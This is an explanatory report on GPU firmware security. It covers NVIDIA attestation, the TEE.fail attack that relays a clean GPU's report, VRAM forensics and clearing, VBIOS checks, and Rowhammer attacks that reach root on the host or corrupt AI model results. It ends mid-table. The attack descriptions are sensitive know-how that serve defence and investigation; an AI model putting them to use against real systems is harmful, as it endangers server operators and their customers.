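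Rollback protection also does not help a GPU that has never received the update. If its fuses still record 3, it will continue to accept the flawed release 3.

### How much has AMD published about Instinct?

AMD has published much less than NVIDIA about how its Instinct data-centre GPUs start. In the May release notes for the MI300X's firmware, AMD (2026) lists a component called ROT, presumably short for root of trust, and another called IFWI, its name for the integrated firmware image. AMD gives version numbers for both, but does not explain in the notes what ROT verifies, whether it refuses older releases, or how a customer could get signed measurements.

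AMD has documented attestation for a different product, the Alveo MA35D video-processing card. *SPDM Attestation* describes a file of reference values to compare with the card's measurements. The attestation uses SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating devices that NVIDIA's GPUs also use. Because the MA35D is not an Instinct GPU, the document is not evidence of what an MI300X can report. AMD's silence about the MI300X's checks leaves customers with less information to judge them, but it does not show that they are weaker than NVIDIA's.

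### Working through one attestation

Suppose a customer is about to send an AI model to an H100 in another company's data centre. To keep the example short, suppose also that the card's entire VBIOS is the word "hello", whose hash begins with 2cf24dba. NVIDIA's white paper and Gu and colleagues describe these main steps:

1. The verifier generates a fresh random number of at least 128 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so an attacker cannot have collected the answers in advance.
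2. The driver passes the number to the GPU. The GPU puts it in a report with its measurements, including 2cf24dba, and signs the report with its attestation key.
3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any certificate in the chain.
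4. The verifier checks the report's signature and confirms that the report contains the random number it sent.
5. It reads the VBIOS and driver versions from the report and downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. These come in signed files called reference integrity manifests.
6. It compares each measurement with the reference values. The value 2cf24dba matches, so the VBIOS passes.

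If the other measurements match too, the customer can mark the GPU as ready. In confidential mode, the GPU does not run CUDA programs until then.

The signature depends on secrets inside the chip. NVIDIA burns a different identity key into each H100's fuses and, according to its white paper, destroys all other copies of the private half during manufacture. The identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, which the GPU derives from a secret in the fuses and measurements of certain firmware. If that firmware changes, the attestation key changes too, which makes it harder for altered firmware to pass as the original.

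The customer can run the verifier inside the confidential virtual machine or use NVIDIA's remote service, which returns a signed result. The remote service stores each random number for 24 hours so that it can reject a second report from the same GPU with the same number. The fields in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* include the VBIOS and driver versions and whether the random number and the measurements matched.

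A complete check also covers the CPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a customer verifying both the GPU's report and one from TDX, Intel's confidential-computing system. The GPU releases the session's encryption keys only after both reports pass.

### Would this catch an attack?

If an attacker changes the VBIOS to "Hello", the signature no longer matches, so the GPU should refuse to run the altered firmware. The owner would probably see a card that failed to start, not a failed attestation.

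Attestation helps if the attacker gets around the signature check. The new VBIOS has a hash beginning with 185f8db3, which does not match NVIDIA's reference value, so the verifier rejects the GPU. To avoid rejection, the attacker would also have to control the code that takes the measurements or signs the report.

An old, vulnerable VBIOS is harder to catch. If the GPU's rollback protection doesn't block it, the GPU starts normally and correctly reports the old version number. The verifier then downloads the reference values for that version, and the GPU's measurements match them. A wiki run by the IETF, an internet standards body, reproduces a sample response from NVIDIA's reference service. The response lists a manifest for VBIOS 96.00.5E.00.01, the earliest version NVIDIA listed for its first release of confidential computing on the H100.

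A customer who checks only whether the measurements matched could accept a GPU running an old version with a well-known flaw. NVIDIA can prevent this by revoking that version's manifest, which makes its remote service reject the GPU. The customer can also set a minimum version and compare it with the version in the result.

A malicious GPU kernel running in VRAM would not change the result, because the GPU doesn't measure GPU kernels. But in confidential mode, the GPU erases its memory when it resets between customers, so the GPU kernel would not remain for the next customer.

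Attestation can also fail when nobody has attacked the GPU. Hopper GPUs can permanently turn off faulty memory channels by blowing fuses, which changes the measurements. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise this repair as legitimate, so the verifier reports a mismatch. An operator who has seen several of these false alarms might ignore a real one.

### What if the attack comes after the report?

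A GPU can pass attestation and be compromised afterwards. If an attacker exploits a bug in the GSP's signed firmware while it is running, a new attestation report might look just as good as the earlier one, because the GPU measured the firmware when it loaded, before the attacker took control. The malicious code would disappear at the next reset unless the attacker had also found a way to make it return.

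The damage could last longer if the attacker copied the attestation key. According to NVIDIA's white paper, the GPU derives the key the same way at every full reset, so a stolen key would probably remain valid after a reset. The attacker could use it to sign false reports until a firmware update changed the key or NVIDIA revoked its certificate. NVIDIA tries to limit this risk by dividing the GSP's software into partitions. According to the forum thread on the root of trust, one partition handles messages from the driver and another does the signing, so taking over the first should not reveal the key.

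This helps only customers who request a report. Without one, the GPU still verifies signatures when it starts, but nobody compares its firmware version and settings with what the customer expected. A host could also falsely claim that the GPU had passed, so the customer has to check the signed evidence or the verifier's signed result.

### Whom does the customer have to trust?

NVIDIA designs the GPU, signs its firmware, issues its certificates and publishes the reference values. Intel describes using two independent verifiers, its own for the CPU and NVIDIA's for the GPU, but Intel's service does not independently determine what an NVIDIA GPU's firmware should be.

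An attacker who stole NVIDIA's firmware-signing key could get malicious firmware past the GPU's signature check, but the firmware's measurements would still not match the published reference values. If the attacker could also publish false reference values, or if NVIDIA released malicious firmware, the GPU would pass attestation.

Customers cannot easily check the reference values themselves. The user who had loaded a modified kernel module also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU. The reply explained what NVIDIA measures but did not give a method. A customer can therefore confirm that a GPU's measurements match NVIDIA's reference values, but has no simple way to confirm that the firmware is harmless.

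### What could outside researchers inspect?

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University made the most detailed independent study of this system. They assigned one of a server's eight H100s to a confidential virtual machine. Parts of NVIDIA's driver are open source, so they added code to record how the driver started the GPU, exchanged keys and requested reports. For the closed parts, they substituted modified libraries and compared what they observed with NVIDIA's patents.

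The researchers could extract real attestation reports and certificates and measure how much of the GPU the host could still reach. They read all 16 MB of the GPU's main register space four bytes at a time, or about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, about 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode. The firewall blocked most access, but the researchers could not determine whether leaving the remaining registers readable was safe, because NVIDIA has not published what they do.

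The researchers also found weaknesses in the messages between the driver and the GSP. NVIDIA encrypts the contents of each command but leaves some of the surrounding information readable in main memory. An attacker on the host could watch the pattern of commands and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some of them. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. None involved running altered firmware on the GPU.

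The researchers could not examine the firmware inside the GPU. They could see the driver send firmware to the FSP, but not how the GSP then started SEC2, the processor that decrypts incoming data. NVIDIA's sources were inconsistent about whether the FSP or SEC2 performed attestation, and the researchers could not determine which by observation. Their analysis of the driver also suggested that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, whereas Linux kernel documentation describes a start-up that does not involve SEC2.

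The study is good evidence of how the driver and the attestation process work. It is weaker evidence that the signature checks have no flaws, because the researchers did not test whether the H100 would reject altered firmware and could not review the code that makes that decision.

### What did TEE.fail do to GPU attestation?

On 28 October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that let them pass NVIDIA's attestation while running a customer's work with no protection. They broke the CPU's attestation and then presented a genuine report from a different GPU, without stealing a key from the GPU or changing its firmware.

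The attack requires physical access to a server. The attacker places a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot on the motherboard, and records the encrypted data that passes through. The attacker also has to modify the host's operating system to route the data of interest through that module. Earlier work put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the research, describes a version the researchers built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

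The researchers exploited a weakness in how the Intel servers they attacked encrypt memory: writing the same data to the same place always produces the same encrypted result. They could not decrypt the memory directly, but they could recognise repeated values. By watching the CPU sign a single report, they worked out which values it was using and recovered its secret attestation key. They could then sign a report for a confidential virtual machine that did not exist.

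Accounts differ on how quickly someone could repeat the attack. An article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a later review, gives about 15. Either would be enough time for a technician to carry out the attack during routine maintenance, but the technician would also need control of the host's software.

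The false CPU report made the GPU attack possible. Normally, the customer trusts the software in the confidential virtual machine to request a report from the GPU that will do the work. Once the researchers could fake that virtual machine, their software could send the request to another computer's GPU instead. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's reports do not identify the virtual machine using the GPU, so the customer cannot tell that the report came from elsewhere.

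The random number does not prevent this, because the attacker can pass a new number to a clean GPU and get a fresh, correctly signed answer. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the method against an application hosting programming notebooks and an interface to a language model, both built on dstack, software for running programs in confidential virtual machines.

An attacker could use the same method to conceal a GPU's altered firmware by presenting a clean GPU's report. The attacker would still need a separate way to get that firmware past the GPU's signature checks at start-up, because TEE.fail does not bypass them.

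AMD and Intel declined to treat TEE.fail as a flaw they had to fix. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation because its confidential-computing system was not designed to resist physical attacks. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that such attacks were out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it could not change the memory encryption on existing CPUs through an update.

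Those positions are hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's. Two months before the disclosure, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed protection against interposers on main memory among the goals of NVIDIA's confidential computing. The GPU cannot meet that goal alone, because the CPU encrypts main memory, and both CPU makers that NVIDIA relies on exclude this kind of attack from their threat models.

Chuang and colleagues expect interposer attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They say some services have begun to defend against these attacks by verifying that a server is in a physically secure data centre, or by accepting reports only from particular CPUs known to be in one.

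## How can GPU-resident code or altered firmware be found and removed?

An investigator has to copy memory before switching off a suspect computer, because cutting the power erases both main memory and VRAM. The card's flash keeps its contents, so the investigator can copy it later.

*The Impact of GPU-Assisted Malware on Memory Forensics* (Balzarotti, Di Pietro and Villani, 2015) tested how much an investigator could learn from main memory alone about which processes were using the GPU, what code they were running on it, and which memory that code could reach.

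The researchers divided GPU malware into three classes by privilege. Userspace malware has an ordinary user's rights and uses the GPU as any program would. Super-user malware has administrator rights but still relies on documented functions. Kernel-level malware also uses knowledge of the graphics driver's internals, so it can rewrite the driver's records. They then tried four hiding techniques under Linux on the GPU built into an Intel Haswell processor.

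| Hiding technique | Class of malware | Processes using the GPU | Code on the GPU | Memory it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Userspace | Found | Found | Found |
| Turn off the GPU's time limit | Super-user | Found | Found | Found |
| End the parent process | Super-user | Not found | Found | Found |
| Alter the GPU's page table | Kernel-level | Found | Found | Not found |
| Delete the driver's record of the GPU kernel | Kernel-level | Not found | Not found | Not found |

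The researchers started an endless GPU kernel that kept increasing a number in another program's memory. When they killed the kernel's parent process, the number kept rising. They had turned off the driver's time limit, which would otherwise have stopped the kernel for running too long. The disabled time limit and the code still in the driver's records were both clues, but there was no straightforward way to link the code to the process that had started it.

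Altering the page table worked because the operating system and the GPU kept separate tables, and the researchers changed only the GPU's. The operating system's records still pointed to harmless memory while the GPU overwrote another program's data. Common tools for copying main memory missed the change because they skip address ranges reserved for PCI devices, where reads can crash the computer.

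After the driver's record was deleted, an investigator could not answer any of the three questions from main memory. The GPU kernel kept running, but the researchers relied on the GPU not being used by any other program at the time.

These results come from one family of Intel GPUs, which use part of main memory instead of having their own VRAM. Balzarotti and colleagues expected a card with its own VRAM to leave even less evidence in main memory.

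### Can an investigator copy VRAM?

In *A step in a new direction*, Bowen, Case and colleagues (2024) built tools that find the NVIDIA driver's records in a copy of main memory, and tested them on a computer with an RTX 3080 Ti. With NVIDIA's open-source driver, their search found all 171 types of record it looked for, plus 19 false matches.

One of these records can list the processes that have used the GPU, with their start and end times. NVIDIA's closed-source driver keeps this history only if an administrator turns it on, and the researchers found no way to turn it on in the open-source version. The operator of a shared server would have to enable it before an incident.

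These tools do not copy VRAM, but f13rce's *VRAMGrabber* uses OpenCL to save a card's VRAM to a file. Bowen and colleagues warn that running such tools changes main memory and possibly VRAM. An ordinary program also cannot normally obtain VRAM that another program is still using, so such tools are better at finding leftover data than active malware.

Maurice and colleagues got a fuller copy of VRAM by bypassing the driver. NVIDIA cards of the time had a 1 MB window through which an administrator could read any part of VRAM, so copying an 8 GB card would take 8,192 steps. Inside a virtual machine, the method returned only meaningless values because the virtualisation software did not give access to the real registers.

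For a 2015 forensics competition, NVIDIA wrote a patch that copied VRAM from within the operating system's kernel, but it worked only with driver version 343.13. In 2024, Bowen and colleagues still listed a modern equivalent as future work.

Copying main memory has become harder too. Oliveri, Cavenati and colleagues (2026) explain that Linux systems increasingly block unapproved kernel modules, which older copying tools need. They built a replacement, LEMON, that uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small checked programs inside the kernel. The restrictions that hinder investigators also hinder malware that needs a kernel module.

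In the Purdue University doctoral dissertation *Digital Forensics and Security Vulnerabilities in GPU*, Albabtain recovered images, web pages and video frames from VRAM. The frames from a 512 × 512 video were incomplete but showed what someone had been watching. Albabtain also reverse-engineered Team Jellyfish's Windows tool, WIN_JELLY, and its keylogger, Demon, and wrote OpenCL and CUDA programs that removed their files from the GPU.

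Such a program could help on a server that has to stay on. Otherwise, switching the computer off is a simpler way to clear VRAM. In both cases, the investigator also has to remove the malware's files from the host, because those files may load the code onto the GPU again.

### What clears VRAM?

Maurice and colleagues' 2014 tests are still the most systematic published comparison here. The table shows their results with memory error correction off and on.

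| Event | Error correction off | Error correction on |
|---|---|---|
| One user's program ends and another's starts | Data remained | Data remained only if the driver stayed loaded |
| GPU reset | Data remained | Data gone |
| Warm reboot | Data remained | Data gone |
| New virtual machine on the same GPU | Data remained | Data gone |
| Power loss | Data gone | Data gone |

A program that fills VRAM with zeros can leave some data behind. The researchers ran one that requested as much memory as CUDA would allocate and overwrote all of it. When they then read all of VRAM through the 1 MB window, they found data the program had missed, because CUDA had not allocated it every fragment of free memory.

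GPUs also have small memories inside the processor. *LeftoverLocals* (2024) found that some GPUs did not clear one of these, called local memory, between GPU kernels. An open-source driver for AMD cards did clear it, but with a separate GPU kernel, so a malicious kernel could run before that one and read the data.

Cutting the power avoids all these exceptions, and hsmr advised anyone who had viewed sensitive data to do this. A card that arrives by post has already lost power. A cloud GPU may not lose power between customers, so its next user depends on the provider to clear it. Amazon told Maurice and colleagues that it was addressing the problem before giving a machine to a new customer, but did not explain how.

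Leftover data is mainly a danger to the previous user, whose secrets it may contain. Altered firmware is more dangerous to the next user than leftover data because it would run by itself.

### Comparing a VBIOS with a known copy

An investigator can copy the card's VBIOS through the operating system and compare it, byte by byte or by hash, with a copy from the manufacturer. ArchWiki's *PCI passthrough via OVMF/Troubleshooting* explains how to read the VBIOS on Linux and uses a free program to identify the images inside the file. When the program reports a "valid ROM signature", it means only that it found the two-byte marker that starts every option ROM, not that it verified a digital signature. Malicious code could easily include that marker.

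A copy of the video BIOS (VBIOS) may itself be false. Linux kernel documentation describes reading an NVIDIA VBIOS through a window in the GPU's own registers. Firmware that controlled this window could return a clean copy while different code stayed in the flash. A rootkit on the host could also change the copy before it is saved, as some rootkits already do to hide from tools that copy main memory.

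An external reader connects directly to the flash chip while the computer is off, so no code on the GPU or in the operating system can interfere. It also copies the entire chip, whereas a copy made through the operating system may contain only the option ROM. But someone has to open the computer, and often take the cooler off the card, to reach the chip.

Data-centre GPUs can instead provide a signed measurement through attestation. The GPU takes the measurement when it starts up, so a false copy made later would not change it. The investigator has to trust the code that took the measurement, but does not have to open the server.

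All these methods need a trusted reference to compare with. NVIDIA's reference values cover its data-centre GPUs, but gaming cards are harder to check. Board makers use different clock speeds, fans and memory chips, so two cards with the same GPU can have different genuine VBIOSes, and one model may have had several VBIOS releases. An unknown hash therefore does not prove tampering. Matching a file from a hobbyist's collection is also weak evidence that a VBIOS is genuine, because the uploader may have copied the file from a modified card.

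Where a file differs from the reference copy is more informative than whether it differs. Changes to memory timings suggest cryptocurrency mining. Changes to the option ROM's code are more worrying, but the investigator can check the UEFI driver's Microsoft signature without a reference copy for that board. The older BIOS image has no such signature, so checking it requires a reference copy.

### A second-hand gaming card

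A buyer whose used AMD RX 580 runs its memory at an unexpected speed needs to check only the card's flash, because the VRAM is already empty.

The buyer should start the card in a spare computer that holds nothing valuable, with Secure Boot on and legacy option ROMs disabled. Malicious code in the option ROM would run during the first start, before the buyer could inspect the card. GPU-Z can then show whether the card is a known counterfeit.

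Next, the buyer copies the VBIOS and compares it with the manufacturer's file for the same card model and make of memory. If, for example, 60 bytes differ, all in the memory timings, and the UEFI driver's signature is valid, a miner probably tuned the card. The buyer can write the manufacturer's file to the card, restart, and check that the speeds are right.

If, however, the 60 bytes are in the UEFI driver and its signature is invalid, the buyer should stop using the card. Anyone who wants to investigate should copy the chip's contents with an external reader before changing them. If that copy contains altered code that is missing from the operating system's copy of the same area, the card or the computer probably returned a false copy. Before treating this as proof, the investigator should rule out a harmless cause, because some option ROMs discard their start-up code after running and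 the operating system may have supplied the copy left in main memory.

An external programmer can replace the altered VBIOS without using the card's own software. Someone without that equipment or a trustworthy file to write should return or discard the card, since an RX 580 isn't worth the risk. Replacing the card would not clean a computer that had already run the altered code. Hudson's Thunderstrike attack used an option ROM to rewrite a Mac's motherboard firmware, so the owner should also check the computer's firmware and reinstall the operating system.

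Signature checks on recent NVIDIA cards make altered code less likely. An unexpected VBIOS on an RTX 3080 is more likely to be a genuine one from another model, and the buyer can restore the correct version.

### A rented server

Suppose a company rents a whole server with eight H100 GPUs, and the previous customer had administrator rights and full control of the cards. *GPU Security*, a page by the computing marketplace Golem, examines what such a customer could do to a GPU. Golem could easily make every card it tested stop responding until the machine restarted. Damaging the card or changing its VBIOS was harder, because on NVIDIA GPUs since Maxwell, only signed firmware can write to the necessary registers. The previous customer would probably have needed a flaw in that firmware to leave an implant.

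An operator's usual cleanup may not include the GPU. NVIDIA's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* describes how the company's management software prepares a server for its next customer by erasing the disks, checking a setting for overwriting main memory and restarting the machine. Operators also verify the firmware of the host and its network processor. The instructions do not mention VRAM or the GPU's firmware, and they call for disconnecting the power and reinstalling firmware only where a site's own policy requires it. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* sets a higher standard. It tells operators to wipe memory and make sure firmware "across all devices is in a known good state".

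To meet that standard for the eight GPUs, the operator could work in this order:

1. Disconnect the server from the mains. This clears VRAM and stops any code running on the control processors, but does not change the flash.
2. Erase the disks, verify the host's firmware, and install a clean operating system and NVIDIA driver. This removes altered copies of the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU.
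3. Request an attestation report from each GPU and check it on a separate machine. A match shows that the measured firmware is a version NVIDIA released. The operator should also check that the version is recent, and that each report comes from a GPU in this server, since a dishonest host could present another card's report.
4. Investigate any mismatch before reusing the server.

If seven GPUs match and one does not, the cause may be harmless, since older drivers do not recognise Hopper's memory repairs. If the server has such a driver, the operator should update it and repeat the test. If the GPU then passes, it can go back into service.

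If the VBIOS measurement still does not match, the operator should take the GPU out of use and keep a copy of its flash as evidence. Reinstalling NVIDIA's signed firmware may fix the mismatch, but compromised firmware could falsely indicate that the update succeeded, so the operator has to cut the power again and get a new report. A GPU that fails a second time should go back to the manufacturer or be scrapped.

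A customer renting a server can do little of this alone, because they cannot open the server or attach a reader to the flash chip. But they can ask the operator for a fresh attestation report, check it independently, and refuse the server if the operator will not provide one. NVIDIA introduced measured boot with Hopper, so with older GPUs the customer has to rely on the operator's word that it has checked or reinstalled the firmware.

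## What would a firmware implant cost an attacker, and what easier routes exist?

An attacker may need only administrator rights or unsupervised physical access to the card to write to its flash, but getting altered code past the signature checks at start-up is much harder.

### How could hostile code still get into signed firmware?

Firmware signed with a stolen key would run on every card that trusts that key. To steal it, an attacker would have to break into the vendor's signing system or recruit someone who runs it, and vendors usually keep such keys in hardware that signs files without releasing the key. The closest case is the 2022 Lapsus$ breach, which exposed NVIDIA's Windows driver certificates. No one has confirmed that it exposed a firmware key. On Hopper and later cards, attestation should still reveal firmware signed with a stolen key.

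An intruder could avoid that problem by changing the firmware before the vendor signs it. In 2020, intruders put a back door into a network-management program made by the software company SolarWinds, which then signed the program and sent it to thousands of customers. GPU firmware altered this way would pass attestation, because it would match the vendor's own reference values. A government could get the same result by ordering a vendor to cooperate. Only examining the firmware itself would reveal the change.

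An attacker who finds a flaw in the signature check doesn't need the signing key. Finding one takes specialists, a supply of cards to experiment on, and probably months or years of work. The closest examples are the attacks on the Nintendo Switch's security processor and the flaw NVIDIA disclosed in 2021 that could let an attacker create valid microcode. Once the flaw is known, exploiting it may require only administrator rights on the target. Attestation is again the most likely way to detect the implant.

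Reinstalling an old signed version with a known flaw takes less research, because the vendor's security bulletins show where to look. The attacker needs administrator rights, a card that accepts the older version, and a flaw that allows code to run each time the card starts. The last condition is hard to meet, because NVIDIA lists only denial of service as a consequence of the flaws it has disclosed in its data-centre VBIOSes. BlackX's operators used this method in 2026 on Windows boot files, not on a GPU. A customer can detect a GPU firmware downgrade by setting a minimum firmware version when checking the attestation result.

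An attacker who tampers with a card during manufacture or shipping has plenty of time to work on the flash chip but still lacks a valid signature. A factory insider might do more, such as altering a card before the manufacturer sets the fuses that determine which key the GPU trusts. The attacker would need an accomplice at the right stage of production and detailed knowledge of the GPU, and the card would still have to pass attestation.

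Governments have interfered with shipments of other equipment. A 2010 NSA document that Edward Snowden leaked describes staff intercepting network devices on their way to customers, installing implants and sending the packages on. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US officials had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch illegal exports to China. The trackers were separate devices, not altered GPU firmware, but whoever hid them was evidently able to open the boxes.

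A technician with access to an installed card can rewrite its flash with an external programmer and leave no record in the host's logs, but the card's boot ROM will still check the new contents at the next start. *GPUBreach* mentions the Thunderspy attack, where researchers with physical access rewrote the flash of Thunderbolt controllers, which did not verify their firmware. To get past the check on a GPU, the technician might try glitching, which requires laboratory equipment and many attempts. Tamper seals or cameras might reveal the visit, and the changed flash might be detected with an external reader or attestation.

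The attacker still has to write code that fits in the flash and keeps the card working normally. There are easier ways to get a server's data or take control of the server.

### From a CUDA program to control of the host

In 2026, three research groups published four attacks that let an ordinary user take control of the host computer by running a CUDA program. All four use Rowhammer, a weakness in memory chips, to change the contents of VRAM while the card is running, without modifying its stored firmware.

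A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge and has to refresh each row of cells before the charge leaks away. Repeatedly opening one row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and some of their bits may flip before the next refresh. A program can therefore change memory it has no permission to write. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first demonstration of this attack on an NVIDIA card with GDDR6 memory, the RTX A6000, a workstation model that cloud companies also rent out. The researchers found only eight flips and used them to make AI models less accurate.

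The arithmetic explains why there were so few. GDDR6 memory refreshes all its rows within 32 milliseconds, in steps of about 1.9 microseconds:

32,000 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 16,800 steps

The early attack opened the row next to its target about once per step, or 16,800 times between refreshes. On the cards that *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested, the most sensitive cells needed between 12,300 and 15,800 openings to flip, so the early attack could flip only the weakest cells.

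Opening the row more often is difficult because the GPU merges repeated requests for the same row, and the memory chip detects busy rows and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. Attackers get around the extra refresh by opening decoy rows, which takes time. Lin and colleagues found that the GPU does not normally merge requests from separate groups of threads, and that the chip's defence acts only about once every 72 steps. They used this to open the rows that cause bit flips about 6.6 times as often as before. On the A6000, flips rose from 16 per gigabyte in the 2025 work to about 114,000.

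### What can one flipped bit do?

The 2026 attacks flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which are in VRAM and record where each program's memory is. The attacker first finds cells that flip on that particular card. The attacker's program then requests and releases memory in a pattern that makes the driver put one of the program's own page tables on a vulnerable cell.

In one case from *GPUBreach*, a page table entry pointed to a page belonging to the attacker, and flipping a single bit in the entry moved that address by 16 MB. The attacker had arranged for another page table to be at the new address, so the attacker's program could now edit its own page table and give itself access to any part of VRAM.

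Each entry also has a field specifying whether the address is in VRAM or in the computer's main memory. By changing that field, the program can make the GPU read and write main memory through DMA. The 2013 keylogger and the 2017 attacks on NVIDIA cards needed a kernel module to gain this access, but Rowhammer can gain it from an unprivileged account.

In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations. They reported detailed results for 16 vulnerable A6000s, which had from 233 to 4,051 bit flips per gigabyte. With error correction off, as it is by default on these cards, the attack took an average of 63.2 seconds to reach all of the host's memory.

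Searching for a suitable cell adds to that time. Hu and colleagues could use only 9.2% of the flips they found, because a flip has to hit the right part of a page-table entry and be far enough from the rows the attacker controls. They found an average of 4.65 flips per hour, or about one usable flip every 2.3 hours. If the same percentage applied to each card, the most vulnerable would give a usable flip in about half an hour and the least vulnerable in more than nine hours. Someone renting a card for a day would usually have enough time.

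In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues found more than 1,100 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a common gaming card. They also gained root, the highest level of privilege on a Linux computer.

### Does the IOMMU stop them?

GDDRHammer and GeForge reach the host's memory only if the IOMMU is off. BIOS settings leave it off by default, according to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Lin and colleagues also describe this as common on Ubuntu. Turning the IOMMU on would confine both attacks to the card, but the attacker could still read and change everything in VRAM.

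*GPUBreach* describes an attack on the host that works with the IOMMU enabled. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to some buffers in main memory, because the GSP uses them to send messages to NVIDIA's driver. An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can write false messages there. The driver didn't check a length in one type of message, so a false value made it write past the end of a buffer and into sensitive operating system data. The researchers used this to get a root shell.

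The researchers ran the complete attack on an A6000 with error correction turned off. Finding each usable bit flip took about three hours, and taking control of VRAM then took less than 20 seconds. The driver attack worked on driver versions from 545.23.08 to 580.95.05. The researchers couldn't produce a real flip on a laptop RTX 3080 or an L4 server card, but the driver attack worked on both when they simulated one.

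NVIDIA could close this route by making the driver check everything it receives from the GPU. The researchers found dozens of places where the driver did not. They told NVIDIA about their findings in November 2025, and the company replied that it might update its security notice on Rowhammer.

### How much does error correction help?

NVIDIA's main advice was to turn on error correction (ECC), which uses about 6% of a card's memory and can slow it by up to 10%. Lin and colleagues concluded from their tests that an A6000 stores one check byte for every 16 bytes of data. This lets the card repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can look like one, in which case the card flips a fourth bit that was correct and continues without an alarm.

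Without error correction, the complete GPUThor attack, including the search for a usable bit flip, took 0.6 to 1.2 minutes on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000. The same exploit with the 2025 hammering method took almost 22 hours on the A6000 and about seven minutes on the A5000.

With error correction on, the attacker needs two or three bit flips close together. The researchers found 94 double errors and one triple error across four of the A6000's memory banks. Of these, 26 double errors and the triple error were in suitable places. The search took about four days, and the attack then gained control of memory in less than two minutes.

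A double error triggers an alarm, but the card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program. The researchers needed less than one millisecond to change the operating system's record of the program's privileges, and the change remained after the GPU stopped. This works only with the IOMMU off, because the attack on the driver that is needed with it on takes too long to finish before the card stops the program. The triple error raised no alarm, so they could use the GPUBreach method to gain root with both error correction and the IOMMU on.

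That last result depends on one triple error on one card. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack gained root access on all four models with error correction enabled, but the researchers tested that setting only on the A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards did not let them turn it on. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls the attack "partially effective". That description is fair for a machine with both defences on, but not for one with error correction off, where the attack succeeded on every model in about a minute.

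The type of memory also matters. GPUThor produced no bit flips on the tested cards with GDDR6X, newer GDDR6 or HBM, the stacked memory in data-centre GPUs such as the H100. NVIDIA's notice indicates that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected, and other researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips, so these tests do not show that data-centre GPUs are immune. However, nobody in these four projects took over a host through an H100.

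### What remains after a Rowhammer attack?

Rebooting removes the altered page tables, but the attacker may already have used root access to install something on the disk. The attacker could also use root access to try to write to the card's flash, though the signature checks would still apply.

GPUThor can make one lasting change to the card. After an uncorrectable error, the A6000 permanently replaces the damaged row with a spare. Each bank has eight spares, and the ninth error sets a flag that marks the card as defective. Lin and colleagues set this flag within 18 hours of hammering. The flag records a fault and contains no code, but an unprivileged user could use hammering to wear out someone else's card or claim an undeserved replacement.

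Administrators may also be able to detect an attack in progress from an unusual rise in corrected errors or replaced rows. But the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and the triple error did not cause any row to be replaced, so an administrator could still miss the most serious case.

An attacker can corrupt a GPU's results or steal encryption keys without any persistence. In one *GPUBreach* experiment, the researchers changed one instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library in VRAM. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Checking the models' weights would not reveal the tampering. In another experiment, the researchers recovered a secret encryption key in 44 of 1,000 attempts, although each key stayed in VRAM for less than a millisecond.

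Stolen administrator credentials are an even easier route. An attacker who has them can copy a model from the disk or replace the math library without a Rowhammer attack. Loaders such as OnionDrop already deliver password stealers, and one IT worker's password may give access to many servers.

### The dispute over back doors in chips sold to China

A vendor could put a hidden function in its own GPUs without stealing a key or defeating its own checks. China's internet regulator raised this possibility on 31 July 2025, when it summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a data-centre GPU designed to comply with US export rules, and to provide supporting documents. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips, and said that unnamed American experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.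 It published no technical evidence with the summons.

NVIDIA denied the allegation. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog the following week that its GPUs have no back doors, kill switches or spyware and should not have them. He argued that anyone who discovered a hidden control could use it, including hackers.

Neither the accusation nor the denial came with anything an outsider could test. A proposal in Congress to add tracking is not evidence that the H20 already had it. Attestation cannot settle the matter, because NVIDIA supplies the reference values. Convincing evidence would have to come from the firmware or the chip itself, such as a command that reproducibly disables a card or code that transmits the card's location.

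### How do the costs compare?

The one clear advantage of a GPU implant over the alternatives is that it could stay with the card. A bootkit gives more direct control of the host, and its author can sometimes use a published flaw. Stolen credentials require no new code, and one account may give access to hundreds of machines. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases described here, not market prices.

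| Method | Cost | Stealth | Lifetime | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
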